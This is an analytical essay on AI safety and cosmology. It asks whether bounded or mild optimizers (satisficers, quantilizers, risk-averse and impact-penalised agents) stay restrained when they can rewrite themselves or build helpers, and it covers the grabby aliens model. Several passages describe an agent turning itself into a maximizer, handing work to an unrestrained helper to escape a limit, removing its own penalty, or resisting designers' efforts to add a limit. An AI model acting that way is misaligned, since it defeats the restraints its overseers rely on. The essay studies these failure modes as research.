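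Arbital distinguishes reflective stability from reflective consistency, which requires only that an agent be willing to replace itself with another of the same kind. A satisficer is reflectively consistent, because another satisficer would probably reach its target. But a maximizer would probably reach the target too, so the satisficer would also accept a maximizer as its replacement and is therefore not reflectively stable.

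### Rewriting yourself to win a game show

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer has a very easy way to reach its target, which is to turn itself into a maximizer. Let $U$ be the number of paperclips. A maximizer of $U$ always takes the option with the highest expected $U$, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so

$$E(U\mid\text{agent becomes a maximizer})\;\ge\;E(U\mid\text{agent stays a satisficer})$$

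unless others punish the agent for being a maximizer. If the satisficer has a complicated plan for reaching its target, it can convert and leave the plan to its new self. For a self-improving agent, that may be the simpler step.

The inequality shows only that a satisficer may convert to a maximizer. If it already expects to reach its target, it has no reason either to convert or to refuse. A reader of Armstrong's post gave a case where only conversion is good enough. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 clips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, so she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5 clips, which is below her target. A maximizer would turn down the 9 and so expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Sally therefore rewrites herself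 as a maximizer before the toss.

She has to do this because she judges each choice separately. Other readers pointed out that if she could choose a whole strategy in advance, she would plan to refuse the 9 and would not need to rewrite anything. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer would often behave like a maximizer anyway. This is true in the game show, because 9 is the most that anyone can expect to win. If her target had been 8.5, Sally would not have needed to rewrite herself.

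A stricter rule might forbid the agent from letting its expected utility fall below the target after reaching it. But the agent could obey by blinding itself or switching itself off as soon as it reached the target, since no new information could then lower its expectations.

### Limits inside and outside the goal

Another reader objected that Armstrong had put the limit in the wrong place. His satisficer's utility rises with every additional clip, and the target is a separate instruction to stop. The reader compared this to describing an honest man as someone who wants as much money as possible and obeys the law, but can exempt himself from the law whenever he likes. The reader proposed instead an agent whose utility is 1 if it expects between 8 and 11 clips, and 0 otherwise. This agent has a reason not to become a clip maximizer, because a clip maximizer would make too many. Armstrong replied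 that the agent is already a maximizer with a bounded utility function, and the two agreed that they were mostly arguing about words.

But where the limit is matters for restraint. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved that an agent able to modify itself in any way will keep serving its original goal if it foresees how a modification would change its later choices and judges the results by its present utility function. Any policy it later adopts will then serve the original goal as well as its first policy would have.

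One example is a chess program that finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1, whatever happens on the board. An agent that judged the future by whatever goal it would have by then would use the bug, and in the worst case would afterward care only about surviving. An agent that judges the future by its current goal and foresees how modifications would affect its later choices would leave the bug alone, because its altered self would play worse chess. An agent that doesn't foresee those effects would be indifferent to modifying itself, and might damage itself by accident.

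If the limit is part of the goal, the agent protects it along with the rest of the goal. It has no such reason to protect a limit that exists only in its decision rule. Everitt and colleagues mention agents designed to try random actions to learn more about the world. These actions usually lower expected utility, so an agent that meets both conditions may rewrite itself to stop taking them. It could also remove a rule that makes it settle for less.

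Expansionist agents protect their goals too. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, describes properties that can take several forms, any of which an agent would want to keep if it had it. The size of a paperclip target seems to be such a property, because an agent that wants 100 clips and an agent that wants as many as possible would each choose to keep its target. Self-modification therefore doesn't by itself push goals toward expansion. But if designers forget to include a limit, the agent may resist their attempts to add one.

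### Small lapses that grow

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent always chooses the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined an agent that may choose any action whose value is within $\epsilon$ of the best. Such an agent can accept a modification that will do great damage later, because discounting makes the damage look small now. If the agent earns at most 1 per step and discounts by $\gamma$, the most it can lose from step $t$ onward is, up to a constant factor,

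$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, the possible loss starts at 0.001 and reaches 100, everything the agent could have earned, after about 1,150 steps. A perfect optimizer whose utility function is wrong by up to 0.001 can lose about 0.2, however long it runs.

These are worst cases for an agent that can make any modification at any time and that nobody corrects. They still matter for mild optimization because a mild optimizer deliberately accepts less than the best. An agent with a modest goal might keep that goal more reliably if it pursued it strictly, but strict pursuit would make it seize its surroundings to increase its chance of success.

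### Hiring an unrestrained helper

An agent that can't edit its own code might still build a maximizer. One reader of Armstrong's post considered this the more serious problem, because building a helper that gathers resources is often a simple way to reach a modest target. Once the agent has what it wanted, it may have no reason to supervise the helper or switch it off. Even a helper that isn't a maximizer, such as a simple machine that copies itself and makes paperclips, could do as much harm.

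A limit in the agent's goal prevents this only if the agent wants to avoid exceeding it. An agent that wants between 95 and 105 clips has a reason to avoid a helper that would make $10^{40}$. An agent whose utility stops rising at 100 clips is indifferent to the surplus, so it objects to the helper only if the helper makes the first 100 less certain.

Designers could forbid the agent to build maximizers, but Armstrong thought it would be very tricky to write a rule that covered everything similar. One reason, according to Arbital, is that even installing a thermostat hands over the job of keeping a room at one temperature, and there is no clear line between a thermostat and an agent. Even within a single program, a step that picks the highest-ranked solution is often as easy to write as one that picks a random good one. Arbital suggests counting a helper's optimization as the builder's own.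 This would let the agent build helpers as mild as itself, but it would require a way to measure how hard a system optimizes.

Even without such a measure, MIRI points out, a quantilizer will tend not to delegate to a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under its base distribution. If one person in 1,000 would delegate the job, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ does so at most 1% of the time. But this protection disappears as delegation becomes normal. If 5% of people would delegate, the same quantilizer might do so half the time.

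### Would rationality turn every agent into a maximizer?

Some writers expect advanced agents to become maximizers because others could exploit them if they didn't. The usual example is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one but that together leave it worse off. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples might pay a cent for each swap and end up with the fruit they started with.

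A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern states when an agent's preferences fit expected utility maximization. They do so if and only if they satisfy four axioms about lotteries:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still does when both are mixed with the same third lottery at the same odds.
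- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

Exploitation does not appear in the theorem. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) reviewed the results cited for the claim that any agent other than an expected utility maximizer can be exploited, and concluded that none of them proves it. Some are about beliefs instead of preferences, and others assume some of the axioms. Money-pump arguments for the axioms exist, but they rely on further assumptions about how the agent behaves.

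Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, it would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If it still has no preference when the dollar is added, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. It might then trade the egg and the dollar for the album, and later trade the album for the egg alone, ending up a dollar poorer.

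The agent can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it would refuse the egg alone and keep the album. Thornley argues that this policy protects the agent from every money pump that targets incomplete preferences, and never requires it to act against its preferences if they are transitive and it can foresee the trades. If it can't foresee them, the policy may lead to a bad result. A critic imagines someone who turns down a first suitor, finds all the later ones worse, and never marries. Thornley would blame such a result on the person's lack of knowledge, not on their preferences.

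*Let's look for coherence theorems* gives a different kind of counterexample. A player can either pass or name an integer, and naming one wins unless it matches a hidden integer. Passing isn't dominated, because any integer the player names might lose. But no expected utility maximizer would pass. If winning is better than passing by $G$ and losing is worse by $L$, naming an integer has higher expected utility than passing when the probability of a match is below $G/(G+L)$, and some integer always meets this condition because there are infinitely many. Critics reply that someone who refuses every bet that could lose, however good the odds, is still making a mistake. They suspect that in complicated environments nearly all sensible strategies will resemble maximization, but nobody in the discussion proves it.

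An agent that became an expected utility maximizer could still be restrained, because the four axioms don't specify what it should value. An agent can satisfy all four if it assigns a utility of 1 to having at least 100 clips and 0 to having fewer, or if its utility rises more and more slowly with each clip. If Armstrong's satisficer came under pressure to be coherent, the axioms would allow it either to value every additional clip without limit or to make the target part of its goal.

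Incomplete preferences also allow restraint without ensuring it. An agent might have no preference between 100 paperclips and a galaxy of paperclips, and still have none if the galaxy became two. It could leave the galaxies alone without being open to exploitation, but it could also take them.

### Can an AI reason its way out of risk aversion?

An agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) may prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the whole universe. Thornley and MacAskill agree that this seems unwise, but argue in *Risk-Averse AIs* that a reflective agent would have little reason to give up such preferences. CARA agents are expected utility maximizers, so they satisfy the four axioms of expected utility theory and avoid the usual money pumps.

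CARA agents also resist an argument that troubles many other cautious agents. Someone who refuses one favorable bet may accept a long series of such bets, because the gains and losses tend to even out. Such a person might then begin accepting each bet as it comes. With CARA, the agent wants the average of $e^{-\alpha X}$ to be as low as possible, where $X$ is its gain, and refusing a bet keeps this average at 1. For $n$ independent bets of the same kind,

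$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\alpha(X_1+\dots+X_n)}\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}[e^{-\alpha X}]\big)^n$$

An agent with an $\alpha$ of 0.01 per dollar refuses a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, because the average of $e^{-\alpha x}$, where $x$ is the gain in dollars, is about 1.43, which is above 1. For 100 such bets the average is $1.43^{100}$, or about $3\times10^{15}$, so the agent dislikes the series far more than the single bet. Most people would want the series, which gains $5,000 on average and loses money only about once in 2,300 times. The same calculation applies if 100 copies of the agent face one bet each and care about their total wealth, so the copies have no reason to agree to gamble together.

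Real AI systems can only approximate CARA, and their approximations may leave them open to exploitation. Thornley and MacAskill reply that every agent with limited computing power has this problem, and changing its preferences wouldn't solve it. Dhoot and colleagues call CARA "(plausibly) reflectively stable", which seems about right, since the argument shows that several well-known objections fail but a capable AI might think of others. A reader of Forethought, the organization that published the proposal, pointed out that even researchers known for a risk-neutral ideal of rationality had partly retreated from that ideal.

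The source of an AI's caution may matter more than the formula. An AI will be neutral about risks to its resources if it values every paperclip equally, knows that resources turn into paperclips at a constant rate, and chooses what it believes best serves its values. Training that makes such an AI cautious must therefore change its values, beliefs or rationality. Thornley and MacAskill expect the values to change, because false beliefs or irrational choices would hurt the AI's performance elsewhere in training. If they are wrong, and the caution depends on a false belief, the AI could lose its caution by learning the truth.

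### Random choices and penalties

Arbital's *Other-izing* describes the open problem of finding a decision rule that suits agents with limited computing power and that they would keep. Satisficing has more than one flaw. For example, if an agent accepts any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95 and has one worth 0.98, it could mix in about a 3% chance of a worthless policy for no reason. Another candidate, the meliorizer, changes its policy only for one with higher expected utility, but becoming a maximizer might be such a change.

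Quantilizers seem to have a similar weakness, because they choose at random. The expected utility of a random choice is the average over its options, so it equals that of the best option only if all the options are equally good. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* notes that an agent with an ordinary utility function would therefore want to edit out the randomness. A quantilizer would rank that edit highly, but could choose it at most $1/q$ times as often as the base distribution does.

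The post also describes an agent that would want to keep the randomness. This agent believes that its utility function has an error it can never fix, and that the error is small on average under the base distribution. It prepares for the worst case. Suppose ten equally common actions have scores from 10 down to 1, and their hidden harm averages 1 unit per action. All 10 units of harm might come from a single action.

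| Picks at random from | Average score | Highest possible average hidden cost | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| the best action only | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| the best two | 9.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| the best four | 8.5 | 2.5 | 6 |
| the best five | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| all ten | 5.5 | 1 | 4.5 |

This agent does best by its own standard when it quantilizes, so it has no reason to become a maximizer. But it would have less reason to choose at random if it could find out which actions cause the harm. To remain stable as it learns about the world, it must also consider what it would have done in situations that never arose. It is also unclear how to create such an agent. In a reply to a Forethought reader, a co-author of *Risk-Averse AIs* called training a quantilizer an open problem.

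Everitt and colleagues' theorem suggests that an agent would keep an impact penalty if the penalty is part of its utility function and counts what the agent does after rewriting itself. In the paperclip example, an agent with a penalty weight of 0.001 picks WORKSHOP for a score of 0.989. If it deleted the penalty, its new self would pick GUARD, which the present agent scores at −999, so it keeps the penalty. If the penalty counts only what the original program does, the rewritten agent can escape it in the same way as a subagent.

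The table shows how each kind of agent would regard a change that removed its restraint, assuming that it understands the consequences.

| Design | Attitude to losing its restraint | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Goal of a number within a range | stable by its own lights | may seize resources to be surer of success |
| Utility that stops rising at a ceiling | stable where the change would make success less likely, otherwise indifferent | doesn't mind if a helper makes far too much |
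| CARA | probably stable by its own lights | its caution may depend on a false belief |
| Satisficer with a target for expected utility | indifferent, or inclined to change if only a maximizer would reach the target | may build a maximizer |
| Incomplete preferences | no preference either way, though not indifferent, if the outcomes fall in a preferential gap | may expand for no particular reason |
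| Quantilizer with an ordinary utility function | inclined to change, but rarely does if people rarely would | delegation may become common |
| Quantilizer that prepares for the worst hidden costs | stable by its own lights | nobody knows how to train one |
| Impact penalty inside the utility function | stable by its own lights | the penalty may not count what successors do |
| Impact penalty outside the utility function | inclined to change | the agent may be able to remove it |

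## Does competition favor agents that expand?

Suppose 10,000 civilizations learn to travel between stars. 9,999 of them stay restrained and use one star each, while the last takes 100,000 galaxies of $10^{11}$ stars each. It then holds $10^{16}$ stars, and all the others together hold about a trillionth as many. Almost every star in use therefore belongs to the one expansionist civilization, even though nearly all civilizations are restrained.

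Adding more restrained civilizations hardly changes this, because it would take $10^{16}$ of them to match the expansionist. How much each one takes matters more. If each restrained civilization in the example had taken a galaxy instead of a star, together they would hold about 9% of the total. The result also depends on there being at least one expansionist. If each civilization independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of becoming one, the chance that any does is about 63% among 10,000 civilizations, but only 1% among 100.

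*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), which sets out the grabby aliens model, uses similar reasoning to argue that even if very few civilizations ever expand quickly and without end, those few could affect the universe far more than all the rest. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations and the cosmological expansion* (2015) applies the idea within one civilization. Once a civilization has filled its galaxy, a mild preference for expansion in any one of $10^{11}$ solar systems is enough to send probes to other galaxies. If each system had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of launching them, about 100 would. But competition can favor expansionists only where agents differ, and if copies of a single agent ran every system, they might all launch probes or all decline.

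### Burning the cosmic commons

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modeled how competition would affect colonists who want different things. A seed lands at a star and grows into a colony, which then launches seeds of its own. Each colony decides for itself, and the process runs long enough for the colonists' differences to matter. The first seed to reach an unclaimed star keeps it, since property rights seem especially hard to enforce against travelers moving at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

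Let $N$ be the number of seeds a colony can afford to launch, and $A$ the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. If a journey covers a distance $x$ and each generation takes a time $T$, the frontier moves at the highest speed that the colonists can sustain:

$$\max\;\frac{x}{T}\quad\text{such that}\quad\frac{N}{A}\ge 1$$

If colonies at the frontier had more than one surviving successor each, some could launch earlier or aim farther, accepting fewer successors in order to spread faster. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This would continue until each frontier colony had one surviving successor on average, however many seeds it launched.

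Colonists would also use enormous amounts of resources to help their seeds survive the trip. Suppose one seed in a trillion survives, and the danger per light-year is constant. A seed twice as hard to destroy would have a one-in-a-million chance, which could justify using up to a million times the resources on it. Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists selected for speed would ignore resources that take too long to exploit, so they could pass through a region without using most of its matter. Slower colonists might come later to use what remains. If they started from the same place and spread at 79% of the first wave's speed, they would cover about half its volume.

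In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) describes life at such a frontier as hard and without luxuries, like that of most wild plants and animals. He gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now.

One of those assumptions is that seeds make many short trips. *Space races* points out that this allows many generations for selection to act on, whereas Armstrong and Sandberg's direct launches to other galaxies involve few. Suppose one kind of colonist leaves 0.1% more successors per generation than another. Its numbers relative to the other kind would grow by only 0.2% after two generations, but about 22,000-fold after 10,000 generations, which is enough to cross the Galaxy in hops of ten light-years.

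Even civilizations that want to expand may not keep spreading. *Expanding advanced civilizations in the universe* divides civilizations into expanding and stagnant types, and finds that the number of expanding ones can settle at a steady level if their net expansion rate is negative. For example, if each colony founded 0.9 others on average before it failed or lost interest, a single founder would lead to only about ten colonies in total.

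### Selection within and between civilizations

Some values lead agents to expand more than others do, so, all else equal, the agents that end up with the most resources will tend to hold those values. Some writers on the long-run future call this the grabby values selection thesis. The thesis is close to a truism, and the dispute is about how strong the effect would be.

Selection can act within a civilization, as its more expansionist members grow faster than the rest, or between civilizations, as the more expansionist ones take more territory. If a civilization fixes its values early, perhaps by giving control to an AI system whose goals never change, only selection between civilizations remains. Otherwise, selection within it probably matters more, because a civilization can contain a huge number of competing groups.

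If two factions race to settle space and only one insists on doing it safely, the careful faction falls behind. If its members instead join the faster project to make it safer, the project's leaders have a reason to remove anyone who slows them down. Skeptics reply that strong selection requires many different agents to compete for a long time. They add that the people now competing to control advanced AI seem more acquisitive than average, but not drastically so.

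Competition for speed also need not favor agents that want speed for its own sake. A civilization that wants the universe to contain many happy people can spread just as fast as one that only wants to spread, by postponing making happy people until its probes have nowhere left to go. Its probes need extra instructions, but these might add only a billionth to the data the probes carry. If the instructions slowed the probes by one part in a trillion, the probes would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year over ten billion light-years. In unlimited space even that lag would eventually matter, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones. But the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies out of reach long before then.

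This strategy takes a lot of patience, which may be easier to build into a probe than to find in a person. It works for any agent that cares about distant galaxies, including one that wants them left alone, which could send probes to guard them. An agent that doesn't care about distant galaxies has no reason to use the strategy and will leave them to others.

Selection may also begin long before any launch. One proposal describes a series of races, each with few winners, among biochemistries, planets, species, regions, countries and companies. The last race is among the individuals who shape the first superintelligent AI systems, perhaps ten or 10,000 people on Earth. Civilizations that cooperate badly would also be more likely to destroy themselves with nuclear or biological weapons. If similar races and dangers exist elsewhere, the values of spacefaring civilizations may vary less than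 the range of possible minds suggests.

But these races favor whoever gets to space first, which does not require wanting to keep expanding. The founder of the fastest-growing company, for example, may have no wish to expand to other galaxies. And if AI systems end up with goals their makers did not intend, it may matter little which makers won.

Starling and Forgan (2013), in *Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation*, simulated competition between civilizations in a model of the Galaxy. They gave each civilization a score from −1, for living in harmony with its home planet, to +1, for exploiting it ruthlessly, and assumed that exploitation makes self-destruction more likely. When civilizations could settle only their own planetary systems, about five times as many survived at the harmonious extreme as at the exploitative one. When they could travel between stars,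 exploitative civilizations did better as travel speeds increased, and at high enough speeds they dominated. But the model allows only exploitative civilizations to travel between stars, and makes the most exploitative ones fastest. So the simulation shows that fast travel can make up for a high risk of self-destruction, but it does not test whether exploitative civilizations would outcompete restrained ones that also traveled between stars.

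### Agreements and faithful copies

A strong enough government could prevent this competition by keeping colonists alike. Hanson imagines one that does so for a million years. If all the colonists wanted to expand slowly, colonization would be slow. But the government would have to be in place when competitive colonization first became possible. While the economy around Earth is growing and innovating quickly, later and richer expeditions can overrun anyone who leaves without permission. Once growth slows and everyone has the same technology, colonists who are far enough ahead no longer need to worry about threats from home.

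A single actor might gain control even earlier. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggests that, unless advanced AI has already given someone a decisive advantage, whoever first starts building a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun would probably gain one.

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future* considers three things that could stop competition from determining the future: a world government, strong agreements among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. Without any of them, the future may be one that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi gives the spread of farming as a precedent. Farmers could feed more people from the same land and so tended to win fights over it, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of being absent, given that the earlier ones are absent, and nothing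 else could prevent such a future, then its probability is at least 12.5%.

AI might help a civilization keep to an agreement, since software can preserve a goal exactly and doesn't have to age. Rivals could also build machines together to enforce their treaties, but they would have to trust each other's engineering. Assadi describes a 2015 contest to write software for nuclear weapons inspections that looked innocent but secretly gave false results. The winning program could classify an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

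Coordination stops competition from determining the outcome, but it does not guarantee restraint. A world government that wanted paperclips everywhere could send out probes even if it had no rivals.

Faithful copying also limits selection, because greedier probes cannot arise if every probe has exactly the same goals. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) considers what might happen if copying is less reliable. Mutant probes might prey on the originals, so that both populations rise and fall instead of growing exponentially. Or the mutants might outcompete the originals and evolve into many species. Error-correcting codes could protect a probe's goals, but they can't prevent the errors Kowald describes, because machines cut and solder with limited accuracy even if their software is copied perfectly. But such errors seem more likely to break a probe than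 to give it a new goal.

### Defense and coexistence

Restrained civilizations could also survive if defense were much easier than attack. In a war between two galaxies 2.5 million light-years apart, a laser beam would arrive without warning, but the attackers would have to aim it using light that left the target five million years before the beam arrives. Projectiles could steer toward moving targets, but at 90% of light speed they would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from their launch, and the defenders would only have to nudge them off course. An invading fleet would have to brake, which would make it easy to see. The war could easily consume more resources than the attackers would gain by winning.

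This advantage belongs mainly to defenders who have already scattered their industry among moving habitats. A planet follows a predictable orbit, so a civilization that stays on one is an easy target for a distant laser. Attack is also easier within a galaxy, where distances are shorter. Hanson assumes that settled stars would take too many resources to invade, but allows that attackers might have enough to destroy them from afar. *Against the Empire* (2008) likewise expects expansion to require far more resources when colonists have to conquer occupied sites, and doubts that colonization would be profitable even without a war.

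If defense is easy, restrained civilizations could keep what they have, as the most isolated hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands may have kept their way of life while farmers could not reach them. But easy defense would not increase their share of the universe. In the example with 10,000 civilizations, even if all the restrained ones were impossible to conquer, the expansionist would still hold all but about a trillionth of the stars.

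When expansionists meet, they have to fight, stop or find a way to share. Sharing can benefit both sides, so competition might favor expansionists that seek coexistence. Such expansionists might avoid making visible changes from the start, because these could make a region less useful to others, reveal its resources or seem hostile. Large construction projects might also slow their expansion. The civilizations that spread farthest could then be hard to see, contrary to what the grabby aliens model assumes.

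The argument is most plausible if civilizations meet often. Until a civilization crossing 100,000 empty galaxies reaches a neighbor, it gains little from leaving them untouched, and by then a civilization that used their matter could be much stronger. Coexistence also depends on what the neighbors want. Explorers and sentries might easily share a galaxy, but two civilizations cannot both have all the energy of the same star.

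### Expanding for security

An agent with modest goals might expand only to protect itself. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* argues that an AI system built to defend people might need to colonize space, even if the institutions controlling it had no mandate to do so. Expanding only after an enemy appears could be too late. If we ignore the expansion of space, a rival that set out from a billion light-years away at 99% of light speed would arrive only about ten million years after the light from its departure. In that time, the defender could settle its own galaxy and its neighbors, but not much more.

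How much the agent would need depends on how strongly physics favors the defender. Suppose an attacker has to use $k$ times as many resources as the defender, and the rival has $10^{16}$ stars. To withstand an attack that used all the rival's resources, the agent would need $10^{16}/k$ stars. If $k$ is a thousand, that is 100 galaxies, and if $k$ is a million, it is a tenth of a galaxy. But a rival that only wanted more resources would not use everything it had to capture one small target. The agent would just need to make an attack use up more resources than the rival would gain, unless the rival attacked out of hatred or fear.

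Colonies can also become enemies. Suppose that settling 1,000 nearby systems would cut the chance of outsiders destroying the agent's home from 1% to 0.5%. If each colony had more than about a five-in-a-million chance of destroying that home itself, settling them would make the agent less safe. Settling more systems could never remove more than the original 1% risk, but each new colony would add its own. With a million colonies, each one's chance of destroying the home would have to be below one in 100 million for settling them to make the agent safer.

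People disagree about how serious this danger is. An essay in Nautilus draws on evolutionary biology and international relations theory to argue that colonizing space could make humanity's annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* replies that this picture of a universe at war is largely flawed. Faithful copying would make colonies less likely to turn on their founder, which would strengthen the case for defensive expansion.

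A modest agent can therefore have reason to expand far for security if it expects a powerful enemy and trusts its own colonies. Otherwise, sensors and a few hidden backups might provide most of the protection it can get, and taking another galaxy would add more danger than safety.

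## What does the grabby aliens model infer from our early date?

If one expansionist civilization can end up with more resources than thousands of restrained ones, it matters a great deal whether any expansionist civilizations exist. Nobody has seen one, but Hanson, Martin, McCarter and Paulson argue in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that they probably exist, and that they already hold almost half the universe. Their main evidence is that humanity appeared only 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, although some stars will shine for trillions of years.

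### Hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed that life on Earth had to get through one or more very unlikely steps, or "hard steps", before it produced people. A hard step has the same small chance of happening each year, and on average it would take far longer than its planet stays habitable, so on most planets it never happens.

If step $i$ would take $a_i$ years on average, the chance of completing $n$ hard steps in order within a time $T$ is roughly

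$$P\approx\frac{T^n}{n!\,a_1a_2\cdots a_n}$$

Suppose each step would take 100 billion years on average and the planet stays habitable for five billion. The chance of success is about 5% with one step, one in 800 with two, and one in 46 billion with six. With six steps, doubling the habitable time makes success $2^6$, or 64, times as likely, and half of all successes come in the last 11% of the available time.

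Researchers have used the same mathematics to model cancer since 1953. A human cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous, and the risk of cancer does rise as a power of time.

On the few planets that complete every hard step in time, each step takes about $T/(n+1)$ on average, however difficult it is, and the same amount of time is left at the end. Hanson and colleagues use this to estimate $n$, the number of hard steps. They take Earth's habitable period, $T$, to be about 5.4 billion years, with 1.1 billion remaining, which suggests 3.9 hard steps. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion years, which suggests 12.5. Their model uses six as a middle value, with a plausible range of three to 12.

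### Why humanity looks early

About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last roughly 2,000 times as long. If their planets can support life, most of the habitable years are still to come. Hard steps make our early date even more surprising, because planets with more time are much more likely to complete them.

Hanson and colleagues combined the power law with estimates of when stars form and how long their planets stay habitable. If there are six hard steps and some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, humanity is among the earliest 1% of civilizations. If no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years, we are still among the earliest 11%. Our date is ordinary only if there are few hard steps and no planet stays habitable for long.

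That calculation assumes that each civilization's arrival has no effect on later ones. Grabby civilizations would expand at a steady speed, last until another one displaced them, visibly alter the space they held and keep new civilizations from arising there. If they fill the universe in the next several billion years, new civilizations will not have trillions of years to arise on the planets of long-lived stars. Civilizations can arise independently only before the space around them fills up, and ours is not early compared with others that arise this way.

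The model assumes that some civilizations expand in this way and does not derive this from a theory of agents. Hanson and colleagues find the assumption plausible, partly because species, cultures and organizations on Earth tend to spread into empty territory when they can, and because local halts rarely stop a spreading process everywhere unless they are widely coordinated. But the mathematics does not settle whether any civilization would expand without end.

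### Three numbers from three observations

The model needs a power, an appearance rate and an expansion speed. The power comes from the number of hard steps.

To estimate how often grabby civilizations appear, Hanson and colleagues treat our date as a random draw from the dates at which such civilizations begin. If they appeared much more often, they would have filled the universe before now, and if they appeared much less often, most would begin long after now. The estimate requires civilizations like ours to arise at about the same dates as those that go on to expand, but it doesn't require our descendants to become grabby. Hanson and colleagues compare us to someone on a strange planet who can tell that she could jump 1.3 meters there, and infers without jumping that gravity is weak.

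Hanson and colleagues infer the expansion speed from the fact that we see no grabby civilizations. In the model, these civilizations hold a third to a half of the universe at the average date when one begins, and most visible ones would look far larger than the full Moon. Fast expansion would explain why we see none, because it leaves little time between seeing a civilization and being inside it. From a billion light-years away, again ignoring the expansion of space, a frontier moving at 10% of light speed would arrive nine billion years after its first light, but one moving at 90% would arrive only about 110 million years after it. Fast expanders would therefore already hold most of the places from which people could see them. Hanson and colleagues find speeds below about a third of light speed very unlikely, and conclude that the true speed is more than half of light speed.

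With these estimates, grabby civilizations now hold 40–50% of the universe's volume. Each will eventually hold between $10^5$ and $3\times10^7$ galaxies, if civilizations stop expanding where they meet. Our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to two billion years. The table shows the range of the middle half of results in two simulated scenarios.

| | Power 6, half of light speed | Power 12, three quarters of light speed |
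|---|---|---|
| Date when a grabby civilization begins (billion years after the Big Bang) | 15.3 to 21.2 | 13.5 to 16.0 |
| Time until it meets another (billion years) | 0.49 to 2.2 | 0.19 to 0.88 |
| Share of the universe still empty | 32% to 83% | 29% to 81% |

These meeting times assume that both sides expand. If our descendants did not expand, the other civilization's frontier would have to cover the whole distance, which would take roughly twice as long.

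### How many stay quiet?

Hanson and colleagues suppose that grabby civilizations develop from quiet ones, with $R$ quiet civilizations for each one that becomes grabby. Our date helps us estimate how many civilizations expand per galaxy, but not directly what share of all civilizations expand, which depends on $R$.

We should expect even one other quiet civilization ever to have existed in our galaxy only if $R$ is above about 10,000. By the paper's way of counting galaxies, the Milky Way has as many stars as about 1,000 average ones. If there is one grabby civilization for every ten million average galaxies, there is one for every 10,000 Milky Ways, so there would have to be about 10,000 quiet civilizations per grabby one for a galaxy like ours to have one. We should expect a quiet civilization in our galaxy today only if $R$ is above ten million, assuming that quiet civilizations last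 a million years on average. These figures assume expansion at nearly the speed of light. At half that speed, the required ratios are four to eight times lower.

One of the paper's authors ran a Twitter poll about humanity's prospects, and the median answer implied an $R$ of about 2.5. With that ratio, the chance that our galaxy has ever had another quiet civilization is about one in 4,000. If our galaxy has had 100 of them, $R$ is around a million, so almost every civilization fails to become grabby.

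A high ratio would not show that civilizations are restrained, because those that die out or never manage to travel between stars also count as quiet. Even with a low $R$ of 2.5, 60% of civilizations could choose to stay at home, although there would be very few civilizations of any kind.

### Models without hard steps

S. Jay Olson had already used humanity's date to estimate how often expanding civilizations appear, and the empty sky to estimate how fast they expand. He modeled how their appearance rate changes over time with a more complicated function than a single power. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for alien technology, reports that Olson's model puts such civilizations around a billion light-years away. His estimate does not depend on hard steps.

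Kipping uses a simpler model in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*. In his model, each galaxy has the same chance per year of launching a wave of probes, and a galaxy the wave reaches no longer produces observers like us. If $X$ is the average number of waves that would have reached a given galaxy by now, the share of galaxies already taken is $1-e^{-X}$. In a universe that isn't expanding,

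$$X\approx\frac{\pi}{3}\,n_G\,\lambda\,u^3\,T^4$$

where $n_G$ is the number of galaxies per unit of volume, $\lambda$ the launch rate per galaxy, $u$ the speed of the wave and $T$ the time since launches became possible. (This leaves out the small chance that the galaxy launches a wave of its own.) A wave's volume grows as the cube of its age, and adding up waves that started at different times gives the fourth power.

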